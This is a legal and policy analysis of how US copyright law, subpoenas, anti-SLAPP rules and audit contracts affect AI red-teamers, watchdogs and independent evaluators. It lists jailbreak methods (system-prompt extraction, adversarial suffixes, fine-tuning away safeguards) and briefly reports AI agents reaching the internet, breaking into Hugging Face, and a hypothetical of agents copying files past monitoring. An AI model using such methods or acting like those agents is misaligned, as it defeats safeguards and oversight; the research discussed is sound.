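Supporters relied heavily on two examples. The first, *MasterKey*, studied jailbreaks on several chatbots. It left out Ernie, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu, from its main experiments partly because repeated attempts led to account suspension. The second was Reid Southen's work on Midjourney, which Southen finished by opening two more accounts.

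Both examples show companies obstructing research, but neither shows anyone holding back because of Section 1201. Perlmutter found no sign that Midjourney had threatened Southen with a claim under that section. She also listed several studies in which researchers had tested jailbreaks on ChatGPT, Claude or Google's Bard without reporting trouble.

The supporters' more general claims about fear were even weaker. They cited *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, which had mentioned the exemption petition as a sign of the problem, so the argument was partly circular. Perlmutter accepted that petitioners can sometimes prove deterrence without a threatening letter. But a Section 1201 claim seemed so unlikely to succeed here that she wanted concrete evidence that people feared one.

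She also thought an exemption for good-faith research could backfire, because people might infer that anyone outside it was breaking the law, when they probably weren't. She recommended refusal, and the U.S. Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024) reports that the Librarian adopted all her recommendations.

### Where NTIA disagreed

NTIA agreed with Perlmutter about new accounts and rate limits. It disagreed mainly about the system prompt, the hidden instructions a company gives its chatbot. The model's training normally stops it from revealing them, and NTIA thought using a jailbreak to extract them was circumvention.

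NTIA also gave more weight to the academics' statements that Section 1201 deterred them, in addition to the risk of suspension. If the Office would not grant a new exemption, NTIA wanted it to read the existing security exemption as covering at least some trustworthiness research, because a biased model might have a "security flaw or vulnerability". Perlmutter declined, partly because nobody had petitioned to expand that exemption, and partly because it requires a lawfully acquired device or the permission of the system's operator, which an uninvited tester of a chatbot doesn't have.

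The table sets out where each technique stood after the decision.

| Technique | Register's view under Section 1201 | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Opening a new account with valid details after a ban | Not circumvention | Little, as NTIA and most trial courts agree |
| Spacing out automated requests to stay within a limit | Not circumvention | Very little |
| Switching internet addresses to avoid a limit | Probably not circumvention | Some, as the evidence was thin |
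| Jailbreak prompts that produce harmful or biased answers | Probably not circumvention | Some, as no court ruling on them was cited |
| Jailbreak prompts that extract the system prompt | Probably not circumvention | Considerable, as NTIA disagreed |
| Adding random-looking text that defeats a model's safety training | Perhaps no different from other jailbreaks | Considerable, as she thought it the closest to ordinary circumvention |
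| Further training that weakens a model's safeguards | A claim would face "several challenges" | Some, as she discussed it only briefly |
| Hacking a login system | Could be circumvention | Supporters did not ask to do this |
| Decrypting AI software on a device | Outside the class she considered | Considerable, as the law names decryption as circumvention |

### A partial win

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, which hosts the Hacking Policy Council, called the outcome a partial win. The Council had repeatedly asked the Office to confirm that common research techniques don't violate Section 1201, and the Office did so for most of them.

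In some ways the Register's interpretation is better for researchers than an exemption, because it doesn't expire after three years or depend on the researcher proving good faith. But an exemption would have been a binding regulation, and the Register's opinion isn't binding. It also doesn't help researchers facing a contract or CFAA claim. Perlmutter added in a footnote that she was not endorsing the practice of opening new accounts after a ban.

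Her reasoning on causation is mostly convincing, since no copyright exemption could have reopened Southen's accounts. But two risks can deter the same person, and removing one can still help. NTIA pointed out that breaking a user agreement may carry a lower penalty than a Section 1201 violation. The difference could be very large, because statutory damages under Section 1201 can add up with every jailbreak attempt. A university lawyer might accept the risk of a closed account but still refuse to approve the project because of the possible damages.

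The request for concrete examples was reasonable, though hard to satisfy. A survey asking researchers which projects they had abandoned, and which law worried them, would have been much better evidence than general statements about a chilling effect.

Perlmutter's view of jailbreaks seems right when the aim is to get a harmful or biased answer. The researcher already has access to the chatbot, and getting such an answer doesn't obviously give access to a copyrighted work. Her view is less convincing for system prompts. Somebody wrote that text, it may be protected by copyright, and users can't normally read it. Perlmutter answered NTIA on this point in a single sentence, so a cautious researcher would treat the question as unsettled.

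Perlmutter also said she would have "significant reservations" about an exemption meant mainly for other people's servers, because of the risk of abuse and because heavy use of generative AI is expensive for the company running it. She suggested that Congress might wish to act instead.

### The 2027 cycle

The tenth cycle is under way. Petitions were due on August 24, 2026, and the Office published its proposed rule on October 28. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) lists deadlines of December 7, 2026 for supporters' first comments, February 22, 2027 for opponents' comments and March 22 for replies. Renewed exemptions will run from October 2027 to October 2030.

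The Office received 43 renewal petitions and sorted the requests for new or expanded exemptions into ten classes. Gayed (2026), in *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One*, names six of them: captioning, disc playback, smart televisions, two on video games and one on repair. None of these six covers research on AI models, but the other four might. If they don't, the next opportunity will be the following cycle, whose exemptions start in October 2030.

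The U.S. Copyright Office's *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions* (2026) lists good-faith security research among the current exemptions, but not AI trustworthiness research. The Register intends to recommend renewing the security exemption and two others that let researchers at nonprofit universities bypass digital locks to analyse large collections of texts and films. According to Gayed, the Office confirmed that this analysis can include compiling training data for AI models. Academics may therefore have clearer permission to bypass digital locks when building an AI model than when testing one for bias.

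The only exemption the Register won't renew through the short procedure is for repairing medical devices. Eight parties petitioned to keep it, but the Office disregarded one petition because it was only two brief sentences. The device makers' association AdvaMed, the manufacturer Philips and three entertainment trade associations opposed renewal, and AdvaMed filed sworn statements from company executives. The repairers must now make their full case again. Philips also opposed a wider repair exemption in 2024, which makes it what Galanter calls a repeat player, with a reason to invest in how the rules develop.

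To win an exemption with a new petition, AI researchers would have to argue that Section 1201 probably forbids their methods. A developer could later quote that argument against them, and it would weaken the 2024 opinion, which is currently their best protection against a Section 1201 claim. Most researchers are probably better off relying on the refusal than petitioning again, unless a developer starts making threats under Section 1201 or a court rules against a tester.

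## What happens when companies use the courts against critics and watchdogs?

A company can sue a critic over published work. It can also subpoena the critic in a lawsuit against someone else, as OpenAI did to at least seven nonprofits in 2025. Both can happen to a watchdog group that works from public records and interviews, even though the terms that restrict testing hardly affect such a group because it has no chatbot account to lose.

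### OpenAI's subpoenas

Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015 and later started a competitor, xAI. In 2024 he sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, arguing that they had betrayed the charity's purpose by building a for-profit business. In April 2025 OpenAI filed counterclaims accusing Musk of a campaign to harm the company (OpenAI, 2025). Meanwhile, OpenAI needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware to accept its new corporate structure, which several nonprofits were campaigning against.

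One of them was Encode, an AI policy group with three full-time staff. It had filed an amicus brief (a submission to the court from someone outside the case) that supported some of Musk's arguments. It had also helped draft SB 53, a California bill on transparency and whistleblower protection at large AI companies. Another was The Midas Project, which monitors AI companies and had published a 50-page report on OpenAI's history. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, was its only employee, according to *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025).

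OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, according to an NBC News count cited in *OpenAI Representatives Are Going to Critics' Houses With Threats and Demands* (Landymore). *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) reports that the company subpoenaed both Encode and its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, personally. OpenAI also sent separate subpoenas to The Midas Project and Johnston, of that organisation. On the evening of August 19, 2025, Johnston's roommate texted him that a man was at the door with legal documents. That month, a sheriff's deputy also came to Calvin's home as he and his wife sat down to dinner.

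Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later published the demands, and *OpenAI #15*, by thezvi, transcribes the nine sent to Encode. Five concerned dealings with Musk and his associates, and two of those also covered Meta and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. In the other four, OpenAI asked for the name of every funder, with dates and amounts, and for all documents about SB 53, OpenAI's governance, and any bid to buy the company. These requests covered a large part of Encode's work, since it had campaigned on OpenAI's restructuring and helped write SB 53.

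OpenAI demanded that The Midas Project identify all its funders and hand over everything it had about OpenAI's governance, but did not ask about SB 53. Johnston said that answering would in practice have meant listing every journalist, congressional office, former employee and member of the public the group had spoken to about the restructuring. According to Johnston, the group would have told OpenAI that Musk did not fund it if OpenAI had simply asked.

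Calvin objected in writing and refused to hand over private messages. He says OpenAI never replied. According to Kwon, Encode's lawyer said some of the documents did not exist and refused the other requests, and discovery then closed with most of OpenAI's questions unanswered. Calvin kept quiet about the visit until October, after the governor had signed SB 53, to avoid distracting from the bill.

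### The rules on third-party subpoenas

A lawyer in a US federal case can issue a subpoena without asking a judge first. Under Rule 45 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, the lawyer must take reasonable steps to avoid putting undue burden or expense on the recipient. Under the ordinary limits on discovery, the documents must also be relevant to a claim or defence, and the request must be proportionate to the needs of the case.

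Someone who ignores a subpoena risks contempt of court and may lose the right to object. The cheapest safe response is usually a written objection, normally due within 14 days. The recipient can then withhold the documents unless the sender gets a court order. Encode successfully used roughly this approach.

The recipient can also file a motion to quash, which asks a judge to cancel or narrow the subpoena. The recipient normally files it in a nearby court, so Johnston could have filed in Oklahoma instead of California. The judge must quash or narrow a subpoena that imposes an undue burden or demands privileged material. Judges usually consider how much the documents matter, whether the sender could get them elsewhere, and the fact that the recipient has no part in the dispute.

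Campaign groups can also use the First Amendment to argue against disclosure. The Supreme Court ruled in *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958) that a state could not force a civil-rights organisation to reveal its members. In *Perry v. Schwarzenegger* (2010), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, gave similar protection to a campaign's internal messages about strategy. If disclosure would probably discourage people from taking part, the party seeking the information must show that it is highly relevant and not available elsewhere. Encode could have made this argument about its donors and its internal discussions of SB 53. The argument would have been weaker for emails to legislators or reporters, which are not internal.

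The sender of a subpoena sometimes has to pay the recipient's costs. A court must sanction a lawyer who fails to take reasonable steps to avoid imposing an undue burden, and the sanction can include the recipient's legal fees. Asking for too much doesn't automatically count as such a failure. If a recipient objects and the judge orders it to produce documents anyway, the order must protect it from significant expense. In *Legal Voice v. Stormans* (2013), a women's-rights nonprofit had spent $20,000 complying with a subpoena in a case about emergency contraception. The Ninth Circuit held that this expense was significant and that the trial judge was wrong to refuse to shift the cost.

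That protection applies only after the recipient has objected and lost. A group that complies without objecting has no automatic right to its costs, and neither does one like Encode, whose objection ended the matter without a ruling.

### What each response costs

Suppose a small nonprofit pays a lawyer $460 an hour, the average rate in the AIPLA survey, and has 10,000 messages that might be relevant. The hours in the table are assumptions, but they are not excessive.

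| Response | Work | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Object in writing and negotiate with the sender's lawyers | 25 hours | $11,500 |
| File a motion to quash | 60 hours | $27,600 |
| Comply in full, with a lawyer checking 50 messages an hour | 200 hours | $92,000 |

A nonprofit could save money by having its own staff read the messages, but 200 hours is five working weeks. The task would have occupied The Midas Project's entire workforce while the attorneys general were close to deciding on OpenAI's restructuring. A lawyer working for free or a legal-defence fund would cover most of the bill, but staff would still lose some time.

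Each additional subpoena cost OpenAI little to write, because its lawyers sent similar demands to several groups. Michael Page, a former litigator who had also worked at OpenAI, said the subpoenas were effectively a "tax on criticism of OAI", whatever the motive.

A watchdog that complies with a demand for its records may lose sources and donors as well as having to pay lawyers. A former employee who spoke to Johnston in confidence would presumably not want OpenAI's lawyers to read the conversation, and others who heard that the lawyers had read it might refuse to talk to watchdogs at all. Donors might also prefer to support a group that had faced no such demand.

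According to Landymore, Johnston said weeks later that insurance brokers had refused to cover the Midas Project because of news coverage of the subpoena. Johnston suggested that making an organisation uninsurable was another way to constrain its speech. Johnston's account is plausible, though insurers may have had other reasons. A subpoena isn't a claim for money, but an insurer can see from it that a very rich company is interested in the applicant. Without cover, a group with one employee would have to pay for its own defence if a company sued over a report, and it might drop an accurate report for that reason.

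The subpoenas evidently did not silence Encode or The Midas Project, since Calvin and Johnston went on criticising OpenAI in public. SB 53 also became law. OpenAI received most of the bad publicity, some of it from its own staff. Joshua Achiam, its head of mission alignment, wrote that the affair "doesn't seem great" and warned against becoming "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one".

### OpenAI's explanation

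Kwon said OpenAI was defending itself against a competitor and wanted to know whether that competitor was funding OpenAI's critics or coordinating with them. Encode had quickly sided with Musk in court, which Kwon found odd for a safety organisation. Ann O'Leary, a lawyer for OpenAI, told reporters that several of the groups "duck, dodge, bob, and weave" about their funders, according to The Decoder.

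Kwon also defended the subpoenas' wording and delivery. He said lawyers routinely ask for "all" documents, then negotiate over what the other side will produce. He also said that OpenAI's outside law firm had used its usual delivery company, that deputies often serve legal papers as a part-time job, and that someone had phoned Calvin beforehand to arrange a time. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*, Kwon denied opposing SB 53 and said OpenAI had only commented on how it fitted with other standards.

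The point about delivery seems fair, since Musk's side used much the same methods and in one case went a good deal further. *Musk Accuses OpenAI Ex-Exec Of Subpoena 'Cat And Mouse'* (Eslinger, 2025) reports that Musk's process servers and investigators tried 11 times to serve a former interim chief executive of OpenAI in person before the judge let them use FedEx. A visit from a deputy at dinnertime is frightening for someone who has never been served before, but it is weak evidence of a plan to intimidate.

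The scope of the demands is harder to defend. Lawyers do start with broad requests and narrow them later, but a one-person nonprofit may have to hire a lawyer before that can happen. Kwon's suggestion that groups without relevant information could "simply respond that way" works only for the requests about Musk, since Encode obviously had documents about SB 53.

Page accepted that OpenAI's counterclaims entitled it to some information about Musk's alleged campaign, but said the requests were not tailored to that. Encode's amicus brief had already disclosed its funding. Three other recipients (The Midas Project, the campaign group Ekō, and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology) had not filed a brief in the case. They shared Encode's opposition to the restructuring, and all four had also publicly criticised Musk. Page is not neutral, having worked with several of them on an open letter,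 but anyone can check these facts.

Timothy Lee, a journalist who had covered such cases for 20 years, had never heard of a company behaving like this. He thought it plausible that OpenAI had hired aggressive lawyers and not supervised them. That would fit with how the demands looked copied and pasted, though Kwon didn't say so when he had the chance.

### Was Musk behind the critics?

OpenAI had some reason to suspect that its competitors were working together. A court filing showed that Musk had asked Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, to help finance a $97.4 billion bid for OpenAI (Rogelberg, *Elon Musk tried to court Mark Zuckerberg*, 2025). Zuckerberg did not join the bid. In August 2025 the court also ruled that Musk had to face OpenAI's unfair-competition counterclaims over his publicity for the bid (Mealey's, *Musk Must Mount Fight Against UCL Counterclaims In OpenAI Suit, Judge Says*,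 2025).

But the court did not allow all of OpenAI's discovery requests. OpenAI had asked Meta for documents about the bid, and Meta objected that OpenAI should get them from Musk and xAI first (Malay Mail, 2025). On August 29, ten days after the visit to Johnston's home, a magistrate judge blocked further discovery into the bid and ruled that questions about Meta's part in it would have to wait (Koenig, 2025, *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role*). Encode could have made much the same argument about the request concerning bids for OpenAI, but Meta had far more money to pay for hearings.

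The evidence linking Musk to the nonprofits is thin. Encode and The Midas Project both say they have never taken money from Musk or spoken to him. An article on the website of MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, reports that Encode has received money from the Future of Life Institute, where Musk is an adviser. Musk gave the institute $10 million in 2015. This connects Musk to Encode indirectly, but it doesn't show that he had any say in what Encode did.

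Kwon also called The Midas Project "suddenly newly formed". Johnston replied that it was 19 months old, which puts its founding around March 2024, within weeks of Musk's first suit against OpenAI. The timing might explain why OpenAI's lawyers were curious, but many people were starting AI watchdog groups then. OpenAI has since published its own account of the dispute, in which it alleges a smear campaign by Musk and his intermediaries and coordination with Zuckerberg, but names no nonprofit as a participant.

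### How the Musk trial ended

In July 2025, well before the trial, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers wrote that both sides "have repeatedly over-litigated this case". OpenAI had raised 55 defences, and Musk had asked her to strike out every one. According to Law360's *Some OpenAI Defenses Nixed In 'Over-Litigated' Musk Suit* (2025), she removed 16, including the argument that Musk had sued too late.

In January 2026 the judge sent Musk's case against OpenAI to trial, finding enough evidence for a jury to consider whether OpenAI had broken its promises to him as a donor (Bloomberg Government, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*). Musk dropped the fraud claims just before the trial began, leaving two of the 26 claims in his November 2024 complaint (Fortune, 2026).

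On May 18, 2026, after three weeks of testimony, a nine-member advisory jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and the judge agreed (Michigan Public, 2026). OpenAI had evidently got that defence back into the case. The jury never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. Musk announced an appeal to the Ninth Circuit (The Decoder, 2026). Swift (2026) reported in *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims* that his lawyers were also preparing for a possible second phase on antitrust claims.

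The verdict therefore did not settle whether Musk had worked with OpenAI's critics. The deadline depended on what Musk knew and when, and it is hard to see how Encode's messages about a 2025 bill could have affected that.

### Suing over what a critic publishes

The best-known recent lawsuits against watchdogs come from social media. Elon Musk's X Corp., which owns the former Twitter, filed two of them in 2023. Neither concerned AI, but one defendant, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), had collected data in a way that X's terms of service prohibited, as an AI tester might.

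CCDH, a nonprofit, used software to collect thousands of posts from ten accounts that Twitter had banned and later reinstated. It then estimated how much advertising money the accounts brought in. X sued CCDH in federal court in San Francisco for breach of contract and other claims, and said it had lost at least tens of millions of dollars because advertisers left after reading CCDH's reports. X did not sue for defamation, which would have required it to show that the reports were false.

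Judge Charles Breyer dismissed X's whole case against CCDH in March 2024 and wrote that it was "about punishing the Defendants for their speech". He accepted for the sake of the motion that CCDH had broken X's terms, but held that X could not use a contract claim to recover losses caused by advertisers' reactions to CCDH's reports. The CFAA claim failed too, because X had not described the sort of technical harm that law covers. X appealed to the Ninth Circuit.

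This is close to the reasoning in *Food Lion*, the case of the reporters with false CVs, and it would help a chatbot tester whose results embarrass a developer. But it is one trial judge's decision, and a company can still seek an injunction against further data collection or claim the costs that the collection itself caused. X has since found another way around having to prove a loss. Its terms have, since November 2024, set a fixed price of $15,000 for every million posts someone accesses beyond a daily limit. An AI developer could write a similar clause about prompts, though US courts may refuse to enforce a fixed sum that works as a penalty.

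X's suit against Media Matters, a left-leaning media watchdog in Washington, has gone very differently. In November 2023 Media Matters published screenshots of advertisements from companies such as IBM and Apple next to pro-Nazi posts. X sued in federal court in Fort Worth, Texas, for interfering with its contracts and disparaging its business. It alleged that Media Matters had used an account that followed only extremists and big brands, then kept refreshing the page until the pairings appeared. X didn't say the screenshots were fake. If X's allegation is right, readers could still have got a misleading idea of how often ordinary users saw such pairings, and a company should be able to contest that.

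In August 2024, Judge Reed O'Connor refused to dismiss X's lawsuit against Media Matters, so Media Matters faced discovery. X demanded information about its donors. That October the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, paused an order to hand over the information because the demand was probably too broad. Media Matters laid off staff in 2024. By mid-2025 the case was still going, and Media Matters had spent about $15 million on legal fees in 20 months and was considering closing, according to the New York Times. That sum also covered disputes with government officials.

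The Texas case doesn't test contract claims, because X didn't bring one. Media Matters brought one in March 2025, when it sued X in California. It argued that X's terms of service required X to sue in San Francisco, and that X had broken them by suing in Texas, Ireland and Singapore. Terms of service can therefore occasionally help users, at least those who can afford another lawsuit.

### Facebook and the NYU Ad Observatory

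Facebook never went to court in its dispute with New York University researchers led by Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy. The researchers ran the Ad Observatory, which studied political advertising. Volunteers installed a browser extension that recorded the ads they saw on Facebook and Facebook's stated reasons for showing them. Facebook's public archive of political ads did not include this targeting information.

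In October 2020 Facebook wrote to the researchers, saying that the extension broke its rules on automated data collection and telling them to shut it down. They kept it running, and in August 2021 Facebook disabled their personal accounts, which also ended their access to its advertising archive and research tools. Edelson said this cut off more than two dozen other researchers and journalists who relied on the project for data.

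Facebook cited privacy and a 2019 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency. Privacy was a reasonable concern so soon after Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had misused Facebook data it got from an academic. But the volunteers had agreed to share what they saw. Within days, an FTC official wrote to Zuckerberg that the settlement did not bar Facebook from making exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest.

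Neither side sued, so no judge decided whether Facebook could use its terms this way. The dispute shows that a company hardly needs the courts when its critics depend on its service. NYU is a large university with its own lawyers, but it did not get the accounts back in time to save the work in progress.

### What anti-SLAPP laws can do

A SLAPP, or "strategic lawsuit against public participation", is a suit brought mainly to burden a critic. Most US states have an anti-SLAPP law, but Congress has never passed a federal one. California's law, which CCDH used against X, is among the strongest. Under it, the defendant must first show that the claim arises from speech on a public issue, or from conduct that furthers such speech. The claimant must then show that the claim has at least some legal and factual merit. Otherwise, the judge strikes the claim and the claimant normally has to pay the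 defendant's legal fees.

This removes much of the pressure that a rich claimant can apply. In California's state courts, filing the motion also pauses discovery, so the defendant avoids what is usually the most expensive stage. The prospect of recovering fees can also persuade a lawyer to defend someone who has no money. In 2024, the European Union adopted a directive with some similar protections for cross-border cases. It lets judges order the claimant to deposit money to cover the defendant's costs.

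Anti-SLAPP laws can apply to contract claims. California's supreme court held this in *Navellier v. Sletten* (2002), and Breyer struck out X's contract claim under the same law. A developer suing an AI tester would try to avoid these laws by saying it was suing over the jailbreaks, not the paper. Breyer rejected a similar argument from X because CCDH had collected the posts in order to publish its findings. But a developer that asked only for its computing costs, and had clear evidence of a breach, might show enough merit for its claim to proceed.

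Anti-SLAPP laws, which let judges strike claims that target protected speech, generally don't cover subpoenas, because a subpoena to an outsider makes no claim against that person. California has a separate rule that awards legal fees to some anonymous internet users who defeat an attempt to identify them, but it would not have covered Encode or The Midas Project. Their protection came from Rule 45 and the First Amendment, neither of which guarantees that the sender will pay for an unreasonable demand.

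Federal courts also limit anti-SLAPP laws, because they follow their own procedure even for state-law claims. The Ninth Circuit applies California's anti-SLAPP law to state claims such as breach of contract, but not to federal ones such as those under the CFAA. It doesn't let defendants block discovery if their motion disputes the facts. In *Gopher Media v. Melone* (2025), it ended defendants' right to appeal immediately after losing an anti-SLAPP motion, so they may have to pay for the rest of the case before they can appeal.

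The Fifth Circuit went further in *Klocke v. Watson* (2019), holding that Texas's anti-SLAPP law does not apply in federal court at all. Media Matters therefore could not rely on the kind of law that had helped CCDH. This gives a company with a choice of courts a good reason to sue a critic in federal court in Texas. The terms of service for Musk's chatbot Grok already send disputes with users to Texas courts.

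## What can an independent auditor enforce against the company it audits?

An independent auditor works with the developer's permission, so it faces little of the legal risk that terms of service create for uninvited testers. But its rights come mostly from its contract with the developer. If the contract doesn't provide access to a system or a right to publish, the auditor can rarely get either from a court.

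The developer usually has more say over the terms of that contract. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) notes that outside evaluations typically happen when a company opts in or pays for them, and that the company controls the terms either way. According to Brundage and colleagues, the parties negotiate each contract separately and keep it, and sometimes the evaluator's name, strictly confidential.

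### What each clause is worth

When a contract is broken, US courts normally compensate the injured party for its own loss. This suits auditors badly because when a developer obstructs an audit, most of the harm falls on people who use or are exposed to the model. A judge can instead order the company to keep its promise, but US courts are reluctant to supervise months of cooperation between parties who have fallen out.

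| Clause | Possible breach by the developer | What the auditor could claim | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope of access | It withholds logs it promised to share | Wasted costs, or an order to hand over the logs | The order may come after the model's release |
| Confidentiality | It trains a model on the auditor's secret test questions | The cost of writing new questions, and an order to stop | Proving what went into the training data |
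| Review of drafts | It cuts material that isn't confidential | A declaration that the auditor may publish the material | The contract may let the developer decide what is confidential |
| Right to publish | It blocks a report that the contract allows | A declaration, and perhaps a little money | The auditor's own loss is hard to price |
| Payment | It doesn't pay | The fee, with interest | The cost of suing |
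| Termination | It ends the audit without the agreed notice | Fees for the notice period | Many service contracts let a client leave without giving a reason |
| Indemnity | It refuses to pay when an outsider sues the auditor | The auditor's legal bill and any damages it owes | The promise covers only the claims it lists |

A liability cap limits most of these claims. If the cap equals the fees paid and the auditor worked for free, the cap could be zero. Commercial contracts often exempt breaches of confidentiality from the cap, and that is the breach an auditor is most likely to commit. The developer could then have an unlimited claim against the auditor while the auditor's claims against the developer stayed capped.

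An indemnity, a promise to cover the other side's legal losses, matters more as models become able to act on their own. In August 2026, OpenAI described incidents in outside testers' environments in which a misconfiguration let models reach the public internet. If a model attacked someone else's computers from an evaluator's servers, the owner might sue the evaluator. A developer's indemnity would pay for the defence. But a contract can also require the evaluator to indemnify the developer, which could bankrupt a small nonprofit.

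Even a good claim may not be worth bringing. Brundage and colleagues roughly estimate that a basic audit lasting a few weeks to a few months costs $300,000 to $600,000. Suppose a developer refuses to pay a $400,000 fee, and the auditor would have a 90% chance of winning after spending $150,000 on lawyers. On average, the auditor would gain $210,000 by suing. But if it loses next year's audit by suing, which would have earned it $250,000 after expenses, it would end up $40,000 worse off on average.

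An auditor that takes no fees still depends on developers for access to their models, which donors cannot provide. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, is funded by donations but acknowledges that developers supply the model access it uses for evaluations and research.

### What the disclosed contracts allow

The most useful public evidence is OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), which reproduces parts of its contracts with evaluators. One excerpt lets an evaluator publish research only if it is non-commercial, reveals no confidential information, and has OpenAI's written approval. Another defines confidential information to include everything the evaluator produces and the terms of the agreement. Under this wording, an evaluator refused approval could not publish its findings or quote the clause that barred publication.

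OpenAI says in its post that it reviews drafts for confidentiality and factual accuracy. The excerpts don't limit the review to those grounds or set a deadline for it, so an evaluator would have trouble enforcing either limit. A court might require OpenAI to use its discretion in good faith, but the evaluator would probably need discovery to prove bad faith.

A third excerpt, apparently from a different agreement, has more generous terms. Researchers can publish non-commercial results without approval if the results came from the publicly released version of the technology. Most confidentiality duties also end after two years, except for trade secrets. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors and never makes payment depend on the results. OpenAI published nothing on termination, liability caps or indemnities.

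The known redactions have been fairly mild. Sato, a METR researcher, wrote that METR's public report on GPT-5 left out details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report. Sato added that none of the cuts affected METR's conclusions or tone. For METR's Frontier Risk Report in May 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could approve which non-public evidence appeared but, according to METR, "had no editorial control".

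Anthropic has shown METR unredacted versions of its risk reports, including the one on Claude Opus 4.6 that METR (2026) reviewed. In an earlier review, of Anthropic's 2025 pilot report, METR asked the company to confirm assumptions on which METR's assessment would depend. METR couldn't publish the answers, so readers had to trust its judgment that the answers were satisfactory. These accounts all come from METR, which wants to keep working with the companies, but naming what is missing lets readers judge how much it matters.

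The arguments became sharper once evaluators started working inside the companies. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks testing Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal AI agents. That summer, METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that the investigators couldn't query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data.

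In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". But in private talks, both companies sought significant control over publication, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026). They feared that embedded evaluators could take trade secrets to a competitor. That fear is reasonable, but a person who knew of past dealings told Reuters that information a company calls crucial intellectual property can overlap with what a reader needs to judge the risk.

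Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, summarises the companies' replies. Anthropic said evaluators it had worked with before decided what to publish, but that it kept a right to approve reports by new evaluators while they learned how its models work. OpenAI said it didn't want to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could disclose when OpenAI had made large cuts. Reuters also saw a contract that, in Stan's account, lets evaluators publish confidential details without the company's consent. That would be far more generous than the other known terms, and a single sentence in Stan's summary is weak evidence for it.

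Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving "employee-like access" and would publish its results. In November, OpenAI began pilots with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols on dispute resolution, publication and cooling-off periods. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that Sam Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, liked the choice of evaluators but thought the pilot fell short of the pledge. An evaluator that has since signed a contract for less access would find it very hard to enforce Altman's public promise.

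Apollo Research did get one valuable term, the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months under that term. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that by December 4 Apollo was saying OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, and that researchers at Nightingale warned the limits could leave Apollo without a definitive finding. Under the 2025 wording, which made the contract's terms confidential, a public complaint like Apollo's could have been a breach. A right to describe the restrictions is probably worth more to a small auditor than a right to sue over them, because it costs almost nothing to use.

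### A serious flaw and no consent to publish

Suppose a nonprofit auditor examines an unreleased model under a contract that includes OpenAI's 2025 approval clause. The auditor finds that the developer's internal monitoring misses most attempts by AI agents to copy files out of the company. The developer replies that the test was unrealistic and that publishing the finding would help attackers. It refuses consent to publish and releases the model a month later.

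After the release, the auditor could repeat some tests through an ordinary account, but the monitoring system is still inside the company, and the contract still requires written approval for anything the auditor learned there.

If the auditor publishes anyway, the developer can sue for breach of contract and perhaps for misuse of trade secrets. *Food Lion* protected reporters from paying for the effects of a true story, but it would help this auditor much less, because the auditor promised not to publish. *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991) is a closer case. Two newspapers named a political consultant after promising him anonymity, and he lost his job. The Supreme Court held that the First Amendment didn't prevent him from enforcing the promise, and he eventually kept $200,000 in damages.

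The auditor could instead ask a court to declare that the developer is withholding consent in bad faith. This would be hard to win because the developer has given two plausible reasons for withholding it. At the median pace of US civil cases, a trial would be more than two years away. The model might be obsolete by then, and the auditor would almost certainly have lost its access long before.

The auditor could also report the flaw to a government. US trade-secret law protects a person who reveals a secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. A bad monitoring system isn't necessarily illegal, but publishing a false description of it might violate California's SB 53, which forbids materially misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk. The protection for reporting covers only trade-secret claims, so the developer might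 still sue for breach of contract, although courts often refuse to enforce a contract that would hide lawbreaking.

The terms that Charnock and colleagues recommend would put the auditor in a much better position. The developer could remove only narrowly defined sensitive details. The auditor would keep editorial control, state whether any cut affected its conclusions, and be able to take a serious concern to the board. The public would learn that the monitoring was poor, but not how to evade it.

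### What current AI laws require

SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that describes how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. Before releasing a new frontier model, they must also report how far outside evaluators were involved. A company could comply by truthfully reporting that it had used none. The law protects certain employees who report dangers, but it probably doesn't cover an outside auditor's staff, because the developer doesn't employ them.

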